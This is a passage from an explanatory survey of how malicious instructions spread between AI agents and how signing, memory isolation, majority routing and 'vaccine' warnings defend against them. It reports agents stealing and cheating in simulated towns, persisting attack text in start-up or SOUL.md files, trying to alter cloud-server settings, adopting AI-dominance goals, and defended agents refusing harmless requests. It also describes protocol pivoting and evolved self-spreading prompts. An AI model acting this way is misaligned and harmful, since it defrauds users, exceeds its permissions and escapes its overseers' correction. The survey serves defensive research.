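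Private memory can preserve an instruction in the same way. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, point out that agents now carry memory files, behavioural preferences and knowledge bases from one session to the next, so an instruction planted there can affect work that begins long after the attack. In the *Agent Smith* equation, durable memory lowers $\gamma$, so the agent stays infected longer and has more chances to infect others.

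### What a new subagent inherits

Some agents can create others. An orchestrator with a hundred delivery claims might create a subagent for each and delete it when the claim is settled. A compromised agent can infect the agents it creates, even if they receive messages only from it.

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, distinguish three ways to give a new subagent its memory. It can inherit everything its parent remembers, a selection, or nothing. Full inheritance is convenient because the subagent already knows the background, but it also receives any malicious instruction the parent has stored. The paper's formal rule for memory isolation says that a subagent's memory must stay within what its mode allows:

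$$m(b) \subseteq \begin{cases} m(a) & \text{full inheritance} \\ \sigma(a,b) & \text{partial inheritance} \\ \emptyset & \text{no inheritance} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the parent, $b$ the subagent, $m$ an agent's memory and $\sigma(a,b)$ the part of the parent's memory that it selects for the subagent. The rule prevents a subagent from seeing too much, but it doesn't check whether the permitted memory is safe. A subagent that inherits a poisoned memory in full still complies with the rule. Under partial inheritance, the parent makes the selection, so an infected parent could include the malicious part. Even a subagent that inherits no memory gets its task from the parent, and the task can contain the malicious instruction.

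Cai and colleagues identify three further weaknesses:

- A subagent may have access to tools its role doesn't need, so an infection gains permissions when it spreads.
- The memories of parent and subagent can diverge after the subagent starts. If the shop cleans the orchestrator's memory at noon, a subagent created that morning may still hold the old copy.
- A subagent can sometimes shut down another that the same parent created. An infected subagent could use this to remove the one that was checking its work.

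The researchers demonstrated all four weaknesses in a standard installation of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, and confirmed them with models from five other vendors. This supports their view that the fault lies in the framework. They designed the attacks to show that each weakness exists, so the results don't measure how often an infection would exploit them in normal use.

The spread of compromise also depends on how long a subagent lasts. If a subagent is deleted after handling a single claim, any malicious instructions in its memory are deleted too, unless it has written them to a shared file. But if an attacker alters the standing instructions from which the framework creates these subagents, every new one starts out compromised, and deleting them won't stop the compromise from recurring until someone repairs the instructions.

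### Eight simulated towns

In the summer of 2026 the New York start-up Emergence AI observed attacks over several days in an experiment called Emergence World 2. The company had already built a simulation platform, described in *Emergence World* (2026), to study whether a compromise spreads through a population of agents and how the population recovers. It released the results of Emergence World 2 on 15 September.

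Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight simulated towns, each with ten agents, that started from the same state on 29 June. Each of seven towns used a single model for all its agents, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth mixed several models. The agents had more than 120 tools, which let them talk, vote, run code and transfer the town's money. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven towns, apparently leaving out the mixed one.

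On the fourth day, the researchers began phishing the agents through their mailboxes and the towns' notice boards. The first message was anonymous and linked to a page that promised free credits and supplied code to run. The second had a similar link but appeared to come from a resident. The third put the instructions in the message itself, to reach agents that had not opened the links. According to Inc. Russia, only seven towns faced the campaign, because all ten agents in the Grok town had run out of energy and been shut down. The experiment's 80 agents therefore include ten that were not tested.

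Agents in all seven towns recognised the threat and warned the others, but some of them still opened the link, ran the code or saved it. In the Gemini town, one agent used the code to raise its own bank balance, and the town's money ended up in the attacker's accounts. Another identified the attack within minutes but later imitated the attacker's style to cheat its neighbours out of money. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the attack code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation.

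About 46 hours after the campaign ended, an agent in the Gemini town found the attacker's link in an old message and tried to open it again. The researchers had taken the page offline, so nothing happened. A real attacker's page might still have been online, and an inspection the day after the campaign would have missed the danger. Qubit reports that no town removed the traces of the attack.

False information persisted too. On the tenth day, the researchers circulated a fake memo saying that human lawmakers planned to shut the towns down. An agent in the DeepSeek town published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but over the next five days agents in that town referred to the shutdown as a real threat more than 500 times. The agent that had published the correction made 56 of those references.

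The experiment gives better evidence of persistence than of spread. The researchers sent the phishing messages to the agents' mailboxes and posted them publicly, so an agent that ran the code may have got it directly from them. The agent that began cheating its neighbours is a clearer case of transmission, but it is only one agent. The researchers ran each town only once and warned that they cannot tell from the results how often such behaviour occurs. The single runs also make the comparison between models weak, because chance alone can end one infection early and let another grow. Emergence AI concludes that safety should be built into the surrounding system instead of left to each agent's judgement. It sells services based on that idea, though it has also made its data public.

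### Commands passed along MCP links

Three weeks later, several news outlets reported that agents in real organisations could pass malicious commands to each other. The New Oil (2026), a Mastodon account, linked on 7 October to an Ars Technica article about this. The findings come from Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher. According to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), he demonstrated attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, a French government digital service and the US federal government.

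Mohiuddin calls the technique "protocol pivoting". An instruction enters through one agent, which passes it to a second agent as a normal task. The second agent might have rejected the instruction from an outside source, but it accepts it from inside the organisation and uses MCP to carry it out. Antipov (2026) notes in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* that the program at the other end of an MCP connection may hold login details and have access to internal services. The instruction thus gains permissions as it moves, as in the last step of the infection cycle.

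The two flaws reported in most detail concern that last step. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases followed web redirects without properly checking where they led, so an attacker could make it contact internal addresses unreachable from outside. Google rated the flaw 8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.5.0. A flaw in Rapid7's Bulk Export tool let an attacker insert content into a database query. It scored 2.7, and Rapid7 fixed it in September. Both are conventional software bugs that an attacker could exploit through a single agent. They are evidence that a malicious command could do damage on arrival, but not of how readily one agent passes such a command to another.

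Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec regards protocol pivoting as essentially a form of prompt injection. That description fits how the instruction gets in, since the first agent still has to mistake outside text for a task, but the new name draws attention to what happens afterwards. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) explains that these attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing what its designers intended. The first reads a document, the second accepts a task from another agent, and the third takes an action it has permission to take.

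## The case for authenticating agents and messages

In protocol pivoting, an agent obeys a malicious command because it comes from another agent in the same organisation. That sender is genuine, but most agents would accept a forged command just as readily. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) cites a survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Supporters of authentication argue that developers should fix this first, because the tools are cheap and decades old.

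Researchers proposed the same remedy for the software agents of the 1990s. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, gave these agents a standard format for asking one another questions and sharing information, but no way to prove who had sent a message. *Secret Agents* (Thirunavukkarasu, Finin and Mayfield, 1995) proposed attaching to each message a hash encrypted with the sender's key. The recipient could use the hash to confirm the sender and detect any change to the text. To prevent replay, each message would carry a single-use ID and the encrypted ID of the next message. A separate agent, the authenticator, would store and hand out the keys.

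Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues also identified weaknesses in their design. Each pair of agents had to keep track of the next message ID, messages had to arrive in order, and an agent that broadcast to unknown recipients had no protection against replay. Registration was a bigger problem. In the paper's example, an agent called DarthVader learns that Yoda has not yet registered with the authenticator, and registers as Yoda. The researchers advised against using KQML for an agent's first registration where such impersonation could matter. They had not yet built their system. *Secure Knowledge Query Manipulation Language* (1998) later proposed adding rules about what an authenticated agent may do.

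### Checking the sender instead of the wording

The argument for authentication is stronger now that agents run on language models, which may act on any text that reads like a task. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes an agent that is analysing documents when it finds a request to verify the system's integrity by locating login credentials. The same words could be a legitimate step in the work or an attacker's instruction. Even a more capable model can't tell which from the text alone, because the answer depends on who sent the request.

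A signature check tests whether a message was signed with the claimed sender's key. It runs as ordinary code, so its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the message is. To get a forged message past it, an attacker has to steal a key or break the cryptography, and a better language model helps less directly with either than with writing a convincing message. Without the right key, the impostors in Bappy and colleagues' pipeline would have failed the check every time, whichever model the agents used.

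Rajagopalan and Rao would therefore let the model propose actions but have fixed code verify each one before a tool carries it out. They compare this to old fault-tolerant computers, which paired unreliable hardware with a reliable checker.

### One refund request, from registration to revocation

Suppose the shop now requires signatures. A request for a $90 refund would go through seven steps.

1. An employee logs in under their own name and enters the orchestrator in a registry that the payment agent trusts. The registry has to verify the employee, or anyone could register an agent under the orchestrator's name.
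2. Software that runs alongside the orchestrator's language model creates a key pair and sends the public key to the registry. The registry signs a certificate, a short statement that this key belongs to the orchestrator. The model can ask the software for a signature but can't read the private key, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal it.
3. The software writes the request as a set of named fields, such as the sender, the recipient, the case number and the amount. It adds a nonce, the current time and an expiry time five minutes later.
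4. It puts the fields into a canonical form, with a fixed order and no optional spaces, as the signer of an agent card does.
5. It signs the canonical text with the private key and sends the request, the signature and the certificate.
6. Before the payment agent's model reads the request, ordinary code checks the certificate and the signature. It also checks that the request names the payment agent as its recipient, has not expired and carries a new nonce. If any check fails, the code discards the request.
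7. If someone steals the orchestrator's key, the shop tells the registry to revoke the certificate. The payment agent refuses the key as soon as it learns of this. If it fetches the list of revoked certificates once an hour, the thief has up to an hour.

If the router changes $90 to $190, the signature no longer matches. If it resends the message the next day, the message has expired, and if it resends it within five minutes, the nonce has already been used. The coffee-machine fraud also fails, as long as the courier agent's signed replies specify which request they answer.

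The time window also keeps the list of nonces short, because the payment agent can delete a nonce once its message has expired. But it requires the two agents' clocks to roughly agree. The 1995 design avoided clocks because its creators considered them hard to synchronise and a security problem in themselves. It relied on its chain of message IDs instead.

### Longer chains and shared files

A signature from the last sender doesn't show who started a chain of delegation, a gap that Lotfi and colleagues found in A2A. Dalugoda proposes a token that travels with the task. It begins with a signed record of what a person authorised, for which session and until when. Each agent that passes the task on adds its own record and a signature covering that record, the original authorisation and every earlier record. If anyone alters a record in the middle, its signature and all the later ones fail. The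 depot agent that needs the shop's shipping login could then show that an employee had asked for the parcel to be traced and which agents had passed the task on.

The recipient can check all this offline with one public key, the session's identifier and the time. But in the protocol's first version, every signature uses the token issuer's key, so the signatures can't prove which agent added a record until a later version gives each agent its own key. Tokens last 24 hours by default, and a thief could reuse a stolen one within the same session until it expires.

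The shop's case file needs protection as well, because an attacker who controls its server can edit it without sending a message. Rajagopalan and Rao link the entries in an agent's stored history with hashes:

$$H_{n+1} = \text{SHA256}(H_n \,\|\, \sigma \,\|\, r)$$

Here SHA256 is a standard hash function, $H_n$ is the hash of the history so far, $\sigma$ is the signature on the request that led to the new entry, $r$ is the result, and $\|$ joins the pieces end to end. If the attacker changes "intact" to "damaged" in an old entry, every later hash changes. The shop must keep the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't write, because anyone who alters the file can recompute its hashes. Rajagopalan and Rao report that their full system, which adds several other defences, detected every attack they tried with no false alarms. They chose the attacks themselves and built the system on a platform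 made by Rajagopalan's company.

### SAGA's central provider

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested SAGA, a system in which a central service, the Provider, controls which agents may contact one another. Users must prove they are human before registering agents. For each agent, the user uploads a batch of one-time public keys and a contact policy, which lists who may contact the agent and how many of the keys each contact may receive.

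If the shop's orchestrator wants to contact the courier agent, it asks the Provider, which checks the courier agent's policy and hands over a single one-time key. The two agents then use a method called Diffie-Hellman key exchange to agree on a secret. Each has a private number, $x$ or $y$, and a public number that it computes from the private one, $g^x$ or $g^y$. Each combines its own private number with the other's public one, and both get the same result:

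$$(g^y)^x = (g^x)^y = g^{xy}$$

The calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime, which makes it impractical for an eavesdropper to recover the secret from the public numbers. The courier agent uses the secret to encrypt a token for the orchestrator. The token contains a nonce, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the orchestrator's public key. The orchestrator attaches the token to each request until it expires or reaches the request limit, and the two agents communicate without going through the Provider.

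The researchers tried eight attacks. Seven failed, including attempts to use an expired token, another agent's token and a copied registration. In the eighth, the attacker held a valid token and could use it until it expired or reached its limit. The victim's owner can block such an attacker so that it can't get another one-time key.

The limit on requests trades speed against safety. For $m$ requests, the added time is roughly

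$$c(m) = (R + t)\left\lceil \frac{m}{Q} \right\rceil,$$

where $R$ is the time for a round trip to the Provider, $t$ is the time for the cryptography (7 milliseconds in the tests) and $Q$ is the number of requests a token allows. The brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a round trip takes 93 milliseconds. With ten requests per token, 100 requests need ten trips and take an extra second in total. With 50 per token they need only two trips, but a stolen token is good for up to 50 requests.

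In tests with ten requests per token and the two agents and the Provider each on a different continent, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes. This is at most 0.6% of the total, since the language models account for nearly all the time.

Syros and colleagues assume that attackers can't steal private keys and that the Provider follows the rules. An attacker who controlled the Provider could ignore every contact policy. SAGA relies on TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, to prevent changes to messages in transit. It doesn't sign individual messages, so an agent can't later show a third party a signed copy of what it received.

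### InterSAGE's identity cards

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card that records an agent's name and key, its developer, a hash of its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. The card also sets an upper limit on the agent's permissions, and a registry signs it. An attacker who took over the delivery company's account could not obtain a card in the original developer's name for their own program. But the registry checks the code only when it issues the card, so detecting a program swapped in later would require another check on the machine that runs it.

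The design specifies key handling in more detail than SAGA does. The private key can be stored in a protected file, in the operating system's key store or in secure hardware, depending on how much protection the operator wants. Replacing a key ends the agent's active sessions. Revoking an agent's card also revokes the cards of every agent it has delegated to, so the shop would not have to track down a compromised orchestrator's subagents one at a time.

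InterSAGE also adds a check on the skills that agents declare on their A2A cards. The distributor of a skill, or the provider of a tool, signs a statement that a particular agent has it. The statement includes the agent's identifier, so a different agent can't present it as its own. This would stop an agent from inventing a qualification, although the signer may know little about how well the agent does the work.

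Zou and colleagues present a design but leave security proofs, performance tests and experience from real use to later papers. Their comparison with more than 50 other projects shows that InterSAGE's design covers more of the problem, but only SAGA has test results.

### Signed A2A cards and unsigned messages

Signed agent cards are already part of a widely used standard, but they protect much less. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, an attacker who alters a card could send the client's requests to a different server, remove a login requirement or list skills that the agent lacks. The client can detect the change by checking the card's signature. In AG2, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately.

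*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that A2A allows unsigned cards and recommends that clients verify signatures when they are present. An attacker can avoid this check by substituting an unsigned card. To prevent this, the client has to know in advance that the delivery company signs its cards, and refuse any that are unsigned.

The client also has to know which key to trust. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that a signature identifies its key and that the client fetches the key from a web address given with the signature. If the client accepted any address, an attacker could sign a false card and give the address of their own key.

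Checking an agent card properly doesn't protect the messages that follow. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which defines the A2A data types, lists a signature field for agent cards but none for messages. Two companies could agree to put a signature in a message's general-purpose metadata field, but a recipient outside the agreement would have no reason to check it.

A2A relies on the connection instead. Lotfi and colleagues note that agents present credentials separately on each connection, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues add that authentication is optional. An encrypted connection keeps outsiders from changing a message in transit. But many companies route traffic through a gateway that decrypts and re-encrypts each message, and whoever controls the gateway can change the message between those two steps.

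### What signing achieved in one test

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured what happens when agents do sign their messages. Their system analysed financial documents using an orchestrator and five other agents, which had jobs such as retrieving documents, running code and checking compliance. They devised 14 types of attack, wrote 50 malicious texts for each, and revised the texts that failed in early rounds. An attack succeeded if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

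Four of the 14 attack types used messages between agents. An agent's reply could contain instructions, imitate a message from the system, ask for work from an agent outside the normal chain, or be so long that it pushed the recipient's standing instructions out of the model's input. These attacks succeeded 31% of the time when the agents' only defence was a standing instruction to reject unauthorised requests.

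The researchers then had each agent sign its messages and attach a record of where the content came from. Recipients set aside anything unsigned. The success rate fell to 2.8%. Signing took 3 milliseconds per message, which added about 45 milliseconds to a typical 4.8-second job of 15 messages.

| Route of the attack | Standing instructions only | With signing | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
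| User's input | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Output of tools | 43% | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 28% | 18% | 3.4% |

Signing made no difference to attacks through user input or tools, which reach an agent before it writes and signs anything. The other three defences were filters on everything that enters or leaves an agent, limits on each agent's tools, and a monitor for unusual traffic. Paul and Nandy report an overall attack success rate of 4.2% with all four defences in place, although the rates in the table average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types.

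The fall from 31% to 2.8% is hard to explain by signatures alone. The researchers credit signing with stopping three of the four message attacks, but not the overlong replies, which succeeded 28% of the time without signing. If the other three had dropped to zero and overlong replies had stayed at 28%, the average would have been 7%. The attacker in this test controls what agents read but has no access to the agents themselves, so a manipulated agent still holds its own key and can sign the instruction it passes on. The record of origin may have helped recipients reject such messages, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

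They ran the attacks on three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest rate among the three for each type of attack. The 31% is therefore out of date. The overhead of signing doesn't depend on the model and would be much the same today.

### MIRROR checks messages without keys

Signatures require every agent to have a key, and someone has to issue, protect and replace those keys across companies that may share no system. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for cases where this is too much work. The sender sends the same message over several routes, such as gateways run by different firms, and the recipient accepts it only if most of the copies match.

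To save bandwidth, only some routes carry the full message. With five routes, three carry the message and its hash, and the other two carry only the hash. The recipient looks for a hash that more than half of the five routes deliver, then takes the message from any route whose text matches it. A route that delivers nothing still counts towards the five, so an attacker can't gain a majority by delaying honest routes.

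The hash alone proves nothing about the sender. An attacker who rewrites a message can compute a new hash for it, and all the routes under the attacker's control will then agree with one another. The method is safe only if those routes are a minority. If the attacker controls $c$ of $k$ routes, the condition is

$$c < \frac{k}{2}.$$

Routes that depend on the same company can all fail together, so the number of routes matters less than who runs them. If one provider carries all five routes, an attacker who compromises it controls every copy. If three providers carry two, two and one, an attacker who compromises one provider controls at most two routes, and the remaining routes still form a majority. An attacker who compromises any two providers controls at least three routes, and therefore the result.

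Ordinary faults also reduce the number of compromised routes that majority voting can tolerate. If an attacker controls two of five routes and one honest route times out, only two honest copies arrive. Neither version of the message has a majority, so the recipient rejects it.

Lun and colleagues recreated the agent-in-the-middle attack of He and colleagues and used it on AutoGen. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on every programming task. With a defence that used five routes, it always failed when the attacker controlled one or two of them and always succeeded when the attacker controlled three or more. The researchers point out that this follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that they built the defence correctly. All five routes ran through a single shared system, so the experiment couldn't show whether different providers would fail independently.

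MIRROR needed no extra calls to a language model. A rival defence, in which a language model judged each message, used 35 times as many tokens (units of text) as the undefended system. In other tests, it blocked up to 44.2% of legitimate outputs. MIRROR has to send more data, and the researchers didn't measure the delay this causes.

To guard against replay, the paper adds a sequence number and a timestamp to the message, so that an old copy doesn't match the current one. It concedes that signatures are stronger, because a signature reveals tampering on a single route without a majority, and recommends them where a company can already manage keys.

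### When a new request repeats an old action

Nonces and sequence numbers stop an attacker from replaying an old message, but an agent can cause the same harm by sending a new one. Suppose the payment agent refunds $90 and its confirmation never reaches the orchestrator. The orchestrator treats the refund as failed and signs another request with a fresh nonce. The request passes every check, and the customer receives $180 with no attacker involved.

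Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents repeat an action when its outcome is uncertain in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, and made each outcome uncertain in one of four ways. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% when the confirmation got lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% when the result was ambiguous and 24% after a delegation or restart. Every run contained an uncertain outcome, so agents would repeat actions less often in normal use. But an attacker who controls the router can create that uncertainty by withholding confirmations.

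Single-use tokens don't help here. The system in the test rejected every token that an agent tried to reuse, but it issued a new token for each of the 4,036 repeated requests. It tracked tokens but had no record that the user had approved only one payment.

The researchers propose a permanent record of the approval. It contains the action in a standard form, the user's confirmation and the number of times the action may happen. A second request for the same action leads back to the same record and creates no new permission. Before calling the payment service, the system marks the permission as in use and attaches a fixed reference called an idempotency key to the call. If the connection fails, the system retries with the same key, and a service that supports such keys returns the earlier result instead of paying twice.

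This prevented every duplicate in the tests, including 12,000 tests in which the researchers stopped and restarted the software at awkward moments. It took an average of 0.92 milliseconds per action. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same information did equally well, so the protection comes from keeping the record and doesn't depend on a special token. However, if the payment service ignores idempotency keys, the system can limit how often it authorises a payment but can't guarantee that the money moves only once.

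The system also has to recognise when two differently written requests would have the same effect. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent requests it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%, and it never mistook requests with different effects for equivalent ones. Xu and colleagues tie each permission to a separate confirmation from the user, so a customer who returns two $90 kettles can still get two refunds.

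## The case for making each agent resistant: vaccines and warnings

An infected agent can sign the attacker's instruction with its own key, and the message will pass every signature check. But the instruction does no harm unless the next agent obeys it. Some researchers therefore try to make agents less likely to obey, by giving each one a warning or a false memory of having refused such an instruction before.

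Making some agents resistant can stop an infection from spreading even if many others stay unprotected. In the earlier example, where each infected agent caused 1.5 new infections on average, the infection would die out if a warning kept just over a third of the agents from ever adopting the instruction. The shop's money needs stronger protection, because only two agents after the order agent have to adopt the instruction for a payment to go out. A warning that cut each of those agents' adoption rates from 50% to 10% would reduce the share of infections that lead to a payment from 25% to 1%.

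### A simulated chemistry laboratory

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods in a simulated laboratory run by seven agents, including Atlas, the project manager, and Deng, the robot engineer. The attacker wanted the laboratory's robot to mix chemicals that would explode.

The researchers compared four defences, and gave each one to all seven agents:

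- **Passive instructions** were generic safety guidelines in the agent's standing instructions, telling it to beware of suspicious messages.
- **Active instructions** also told the agent to work against the spread of malicious instructions.
- **A passive vaccine** was a false memory in which the agent had received a malicious message and refused to follow it.
- **An active vaccine** was a false memory in which the agent had refused and also taken steps to stop the spread by messaging the others.

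The vaccine became the agent's first memory. Its story had nothing to do with explosions, so the agent had to generalise from it to a different kind of attack. In one version, someone asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to a given address.

Each run began with an ordinary research task for Atlas, which assigned work to the other agents. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of them at random. They never sent it to Atlas, whose authority would have helped the attack, or to Deng, which would probably have obeyed without passing the instruction on. A run ended when an agent submitted code that would cause the explosion, the agents stopped writing to one another, or they reached the message limit. GPT-4o judged whether each request to run code was dangerous.

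The researchers wrote 12 malicious prompts and ran each one three times with every combination of model and defence, for 36 runs per combination. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

In one undefended run, the instruction went to an agent, Faraday, which passed it to Curie. Curie suspended the real project and told Atlas, and Atlas told Deng to prepare the robot. In a run with active vaccines, the first agent also adopted the instruction and forwarded it as an emergency, but the recipients flagged it as suspicious to the others and the attack spread no further.

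### Safety and cooperation

An agent that refused everything would be safe but useless, so Peigné and colleagues also measured how often agents accepted harmless but unusual requests. They took 30 agents from normal runs, each with a history of seven messages, and added each defence in turn. GPT-4o judged whether the agent did what it was asked in each of 5,400 trials. The averages were as follows.

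| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |

Peigné and colleagues conclude that the defences tend to make agents less cooperative, but on average only the instructions did. Agents with passive instructions rejected nearly half of the harmless requests, while vaccinated agents accepted as many as undefended ones. In the shop, the orchestrator might ask for a refund by bank transfer because the customer's card has expired, and a payment agent with instructions like these could easily refuse.

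One possible reason is that an instruction to beware of suspicious messages does not specify what counts as suspicious, whereas a vaccine gives the model a clear example. The experiment did not test this explanation. It also relied on the assumption that an agent given a defence halfway through its work behaves like one that had it from the start.

The differences in safety between the best defences are small. Each average covers 180 runs, so the active vaccine prevented an explosion in 162 runs and active instructions did so in 158. Each rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points, and the two ranges overlap. The active vaccine prevented an explosion in 24 more runs than no defence did, and that gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

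GPT-4o mini, the weakest model at resisting the attack, accounts for 13 of the 24 extra safe runs in that gain. It avoided the explosion in half of its undefended runs. Passive vaccines left that figure at 50%, but active vaccines raised it to 86.1% and active instructions to 80.6%. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, by contrast, passive vaccines prevented every explosion. A defence that works well on average may therefore do nothing for the most vulnerable model, so a company would have to test it on the model it uses.

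Another weakness of vaccines is that an attacker may be able to write to the same memory. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a malicious member works with honest agents on several tasks and gets three chances by default to plant a false record in their memory of the collaboration. It later joins them on another task and argues for a particular wrong answer. An honest agent that retrieves the planted record finds a "correction" supporting that answer, apparently learned from a past success, and may give it more weight than an ordinary message. A vaccine relies on the same tendency to trust remembered experience, so the defender has to control who can add memories.

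### Mind viruses in a coding team

The models in the laboratory study are long out of date. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger study that used newer models and gave the agents files, memory and a command line. The researchers define a mind virus as an idea or goal that, once an agent adopts it, leads the agent to pass it on. They work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, and Anthropic makes some of the models they compared.

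It is hard to guess which wording will spread, so the researchers searched for it automatically. Another model, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly revised a set of attack texts, and the versions that spread best went into the next round.

In the first of two settings, six agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. One agent had the attack text in its standing instructions and could only send private messages. The other five could also edit files, run commands and keep notes in a private memory file. At the end, they received an automated message that their context was about to be erased, and they had one more turn to write down what mattered to them.

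A language model then read each agent's memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. A score of 3 meant that the agent's notes clearly advocated the idea, and only a 3 counted as an infection. The researchers had also tried judging the whole transcript and questioning the agents afterwards, but found both methods too noisy.

Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly benign. The other two were the dominance of one country over others and the dominance of AI over humans. The benign ideas spread more easily. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B all adopted the idea of AI dominance in some runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. Most models were susceptible to the idea about AI welfare. DeepSeek V3.2 appeared not to be, but the researchers think it failed to write to its memory file, so a low score does not always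 indicate resistance.

In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up whale welfare and began writing software to translate whale calls. They planned to contact whale researchers but had no email. In a Gemini team infected with AI supremacy, agents stopped their assigned work and changed a start-up file so that the message would keep reappearing. One agent tried to write to the internal settings of the cloud server it ran on, the only such attempt in 20 runs. The researchers describe truly harmful actions as rare.

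The ideas spread much less when the first agent could write to only one other agent, because that second agent usually failed to convince any others. Much of the apparent spread in the fully connected team therefore came directly from the first agent.

### Chains of brief meetings

The second setting tested whether a mind virus could keep spreading without its original source. An infected agent met a clean one, and each had ten turns to exchange messages and use its own computer. The software then erased both agents' conversations and left only their files. If the clean agent had become infected, it then met a new clean agent. In most of these tests, a judge counted an agent as infected if its files contained the idea and would probably lead the agent to spread it at its next meeting.

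Each agent could edit its own file called SOUL.md, a name borrowed from OpenClaw, which the software inserted into the agent's standing instructions every time it started. In tests with texts that called for a specific action, 88% of the infected agents stored the attack in this file, and they infected the next agent 55% of the time. The other 12% stored it in a different file and infected the next agent only 17% of the time, mostly because they never raised the subject with it.

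At 55%, an infection grows if each infected agent meets at least two clean ones on average, while at 17% each must meet about six. A developer could therefore slow the spread considerably by preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions.

Ideas also changed as agents retold them. After several retellings, a text promoting American dominance had become a note about the agents' dependence on Linux and a common family of processors. The automatic search got around this by adding requests to copy the text word for word. The ideas in some of the resulting texts stayed mostly intact over ten meetings.

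The researchers also evolved texts that asked agents to carry out specific tasks. Two of the tasks were creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency and quietly altering a programming tool. The other two, which were more dangerous, were deleting a user's files and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four texts spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. An attempt to evolve a text for stealing secrets failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

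More capable models were not always more resistant. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, but it was about as susceptible to these action texts as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the attack in its SOUL.md file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md file didn't define a character for it. This suggests that how a developer trains a model affects its resistance at least as much as its general ability does.

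Agents with no task and an empty SOUL.md file were infected most easily. A coding task helped mainly by distracting infected agents from passing the text on. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were talking over a social network.

That suspicion may help explain why the researchers found so little spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Among posts collected up to March 2026, they identified about 2,000 that tried to start something like a mind virus. The most prominent campaign asked agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation in their future posts. Seven accounts, probably run by one person, produced most of the posts. A few other agents joined in, but posting quickly declined once those accounts stopped. When the researchers built their own copy of the network, no text they evolved reached a second agent through ordinary posts.

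### A three-sentence warning

The most effective protection in the study was a short paragraph at the end of the SOUL.md file. It stated that some agents had caught mind viruses and instructed the agent to recognise them and help stop their spread. It defined a mind virus as a request to do something and pass the request on to the next agent, and told the agent not to comply with one. The researchers used a language model's first draft of the paragraph unchanged.

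None of the four action texts spread among agents that had this warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the attack from its file. In terms of the *Agent Smith* equation, the warning lowered the chance of infection ($\beta$) and helped other agents recover (raising $\gamma$). Active vaccines in the laboratory were meant to work similarly.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then ran their automatic search against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had the warning. Kimi K2.5 had access to the failed conversations, which showed what its texts had to overcome. In 15 generations it produced more than 150 texts, and none spread beyond one agent. Occasionally an agent carried out the action but refused to pass on the request. One revised version of the cryptocurrency text, with a much subtler request to be copied, reached the next agent about 5% of the time.

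These results measure infection but not cooperation, and the laboratory study gives a reason to check both. Legitimate instructions sometimes fit the warning's description. For example, the shop's orchestrator might tell the order agent to use a new returns form and to inform the courier agent, and an agent that applied the warning literally would refuse.

### Attacks that a warning can miss

One objection is that a warning can't reliably protect a model from malicious text, because the model reads both in the same sequence. In Paul and Nandy's tests, standing instructions often failed to stop attacks between agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues concede that a jailbreak, a text designed to make a model ignore its rules, might override their warning too.

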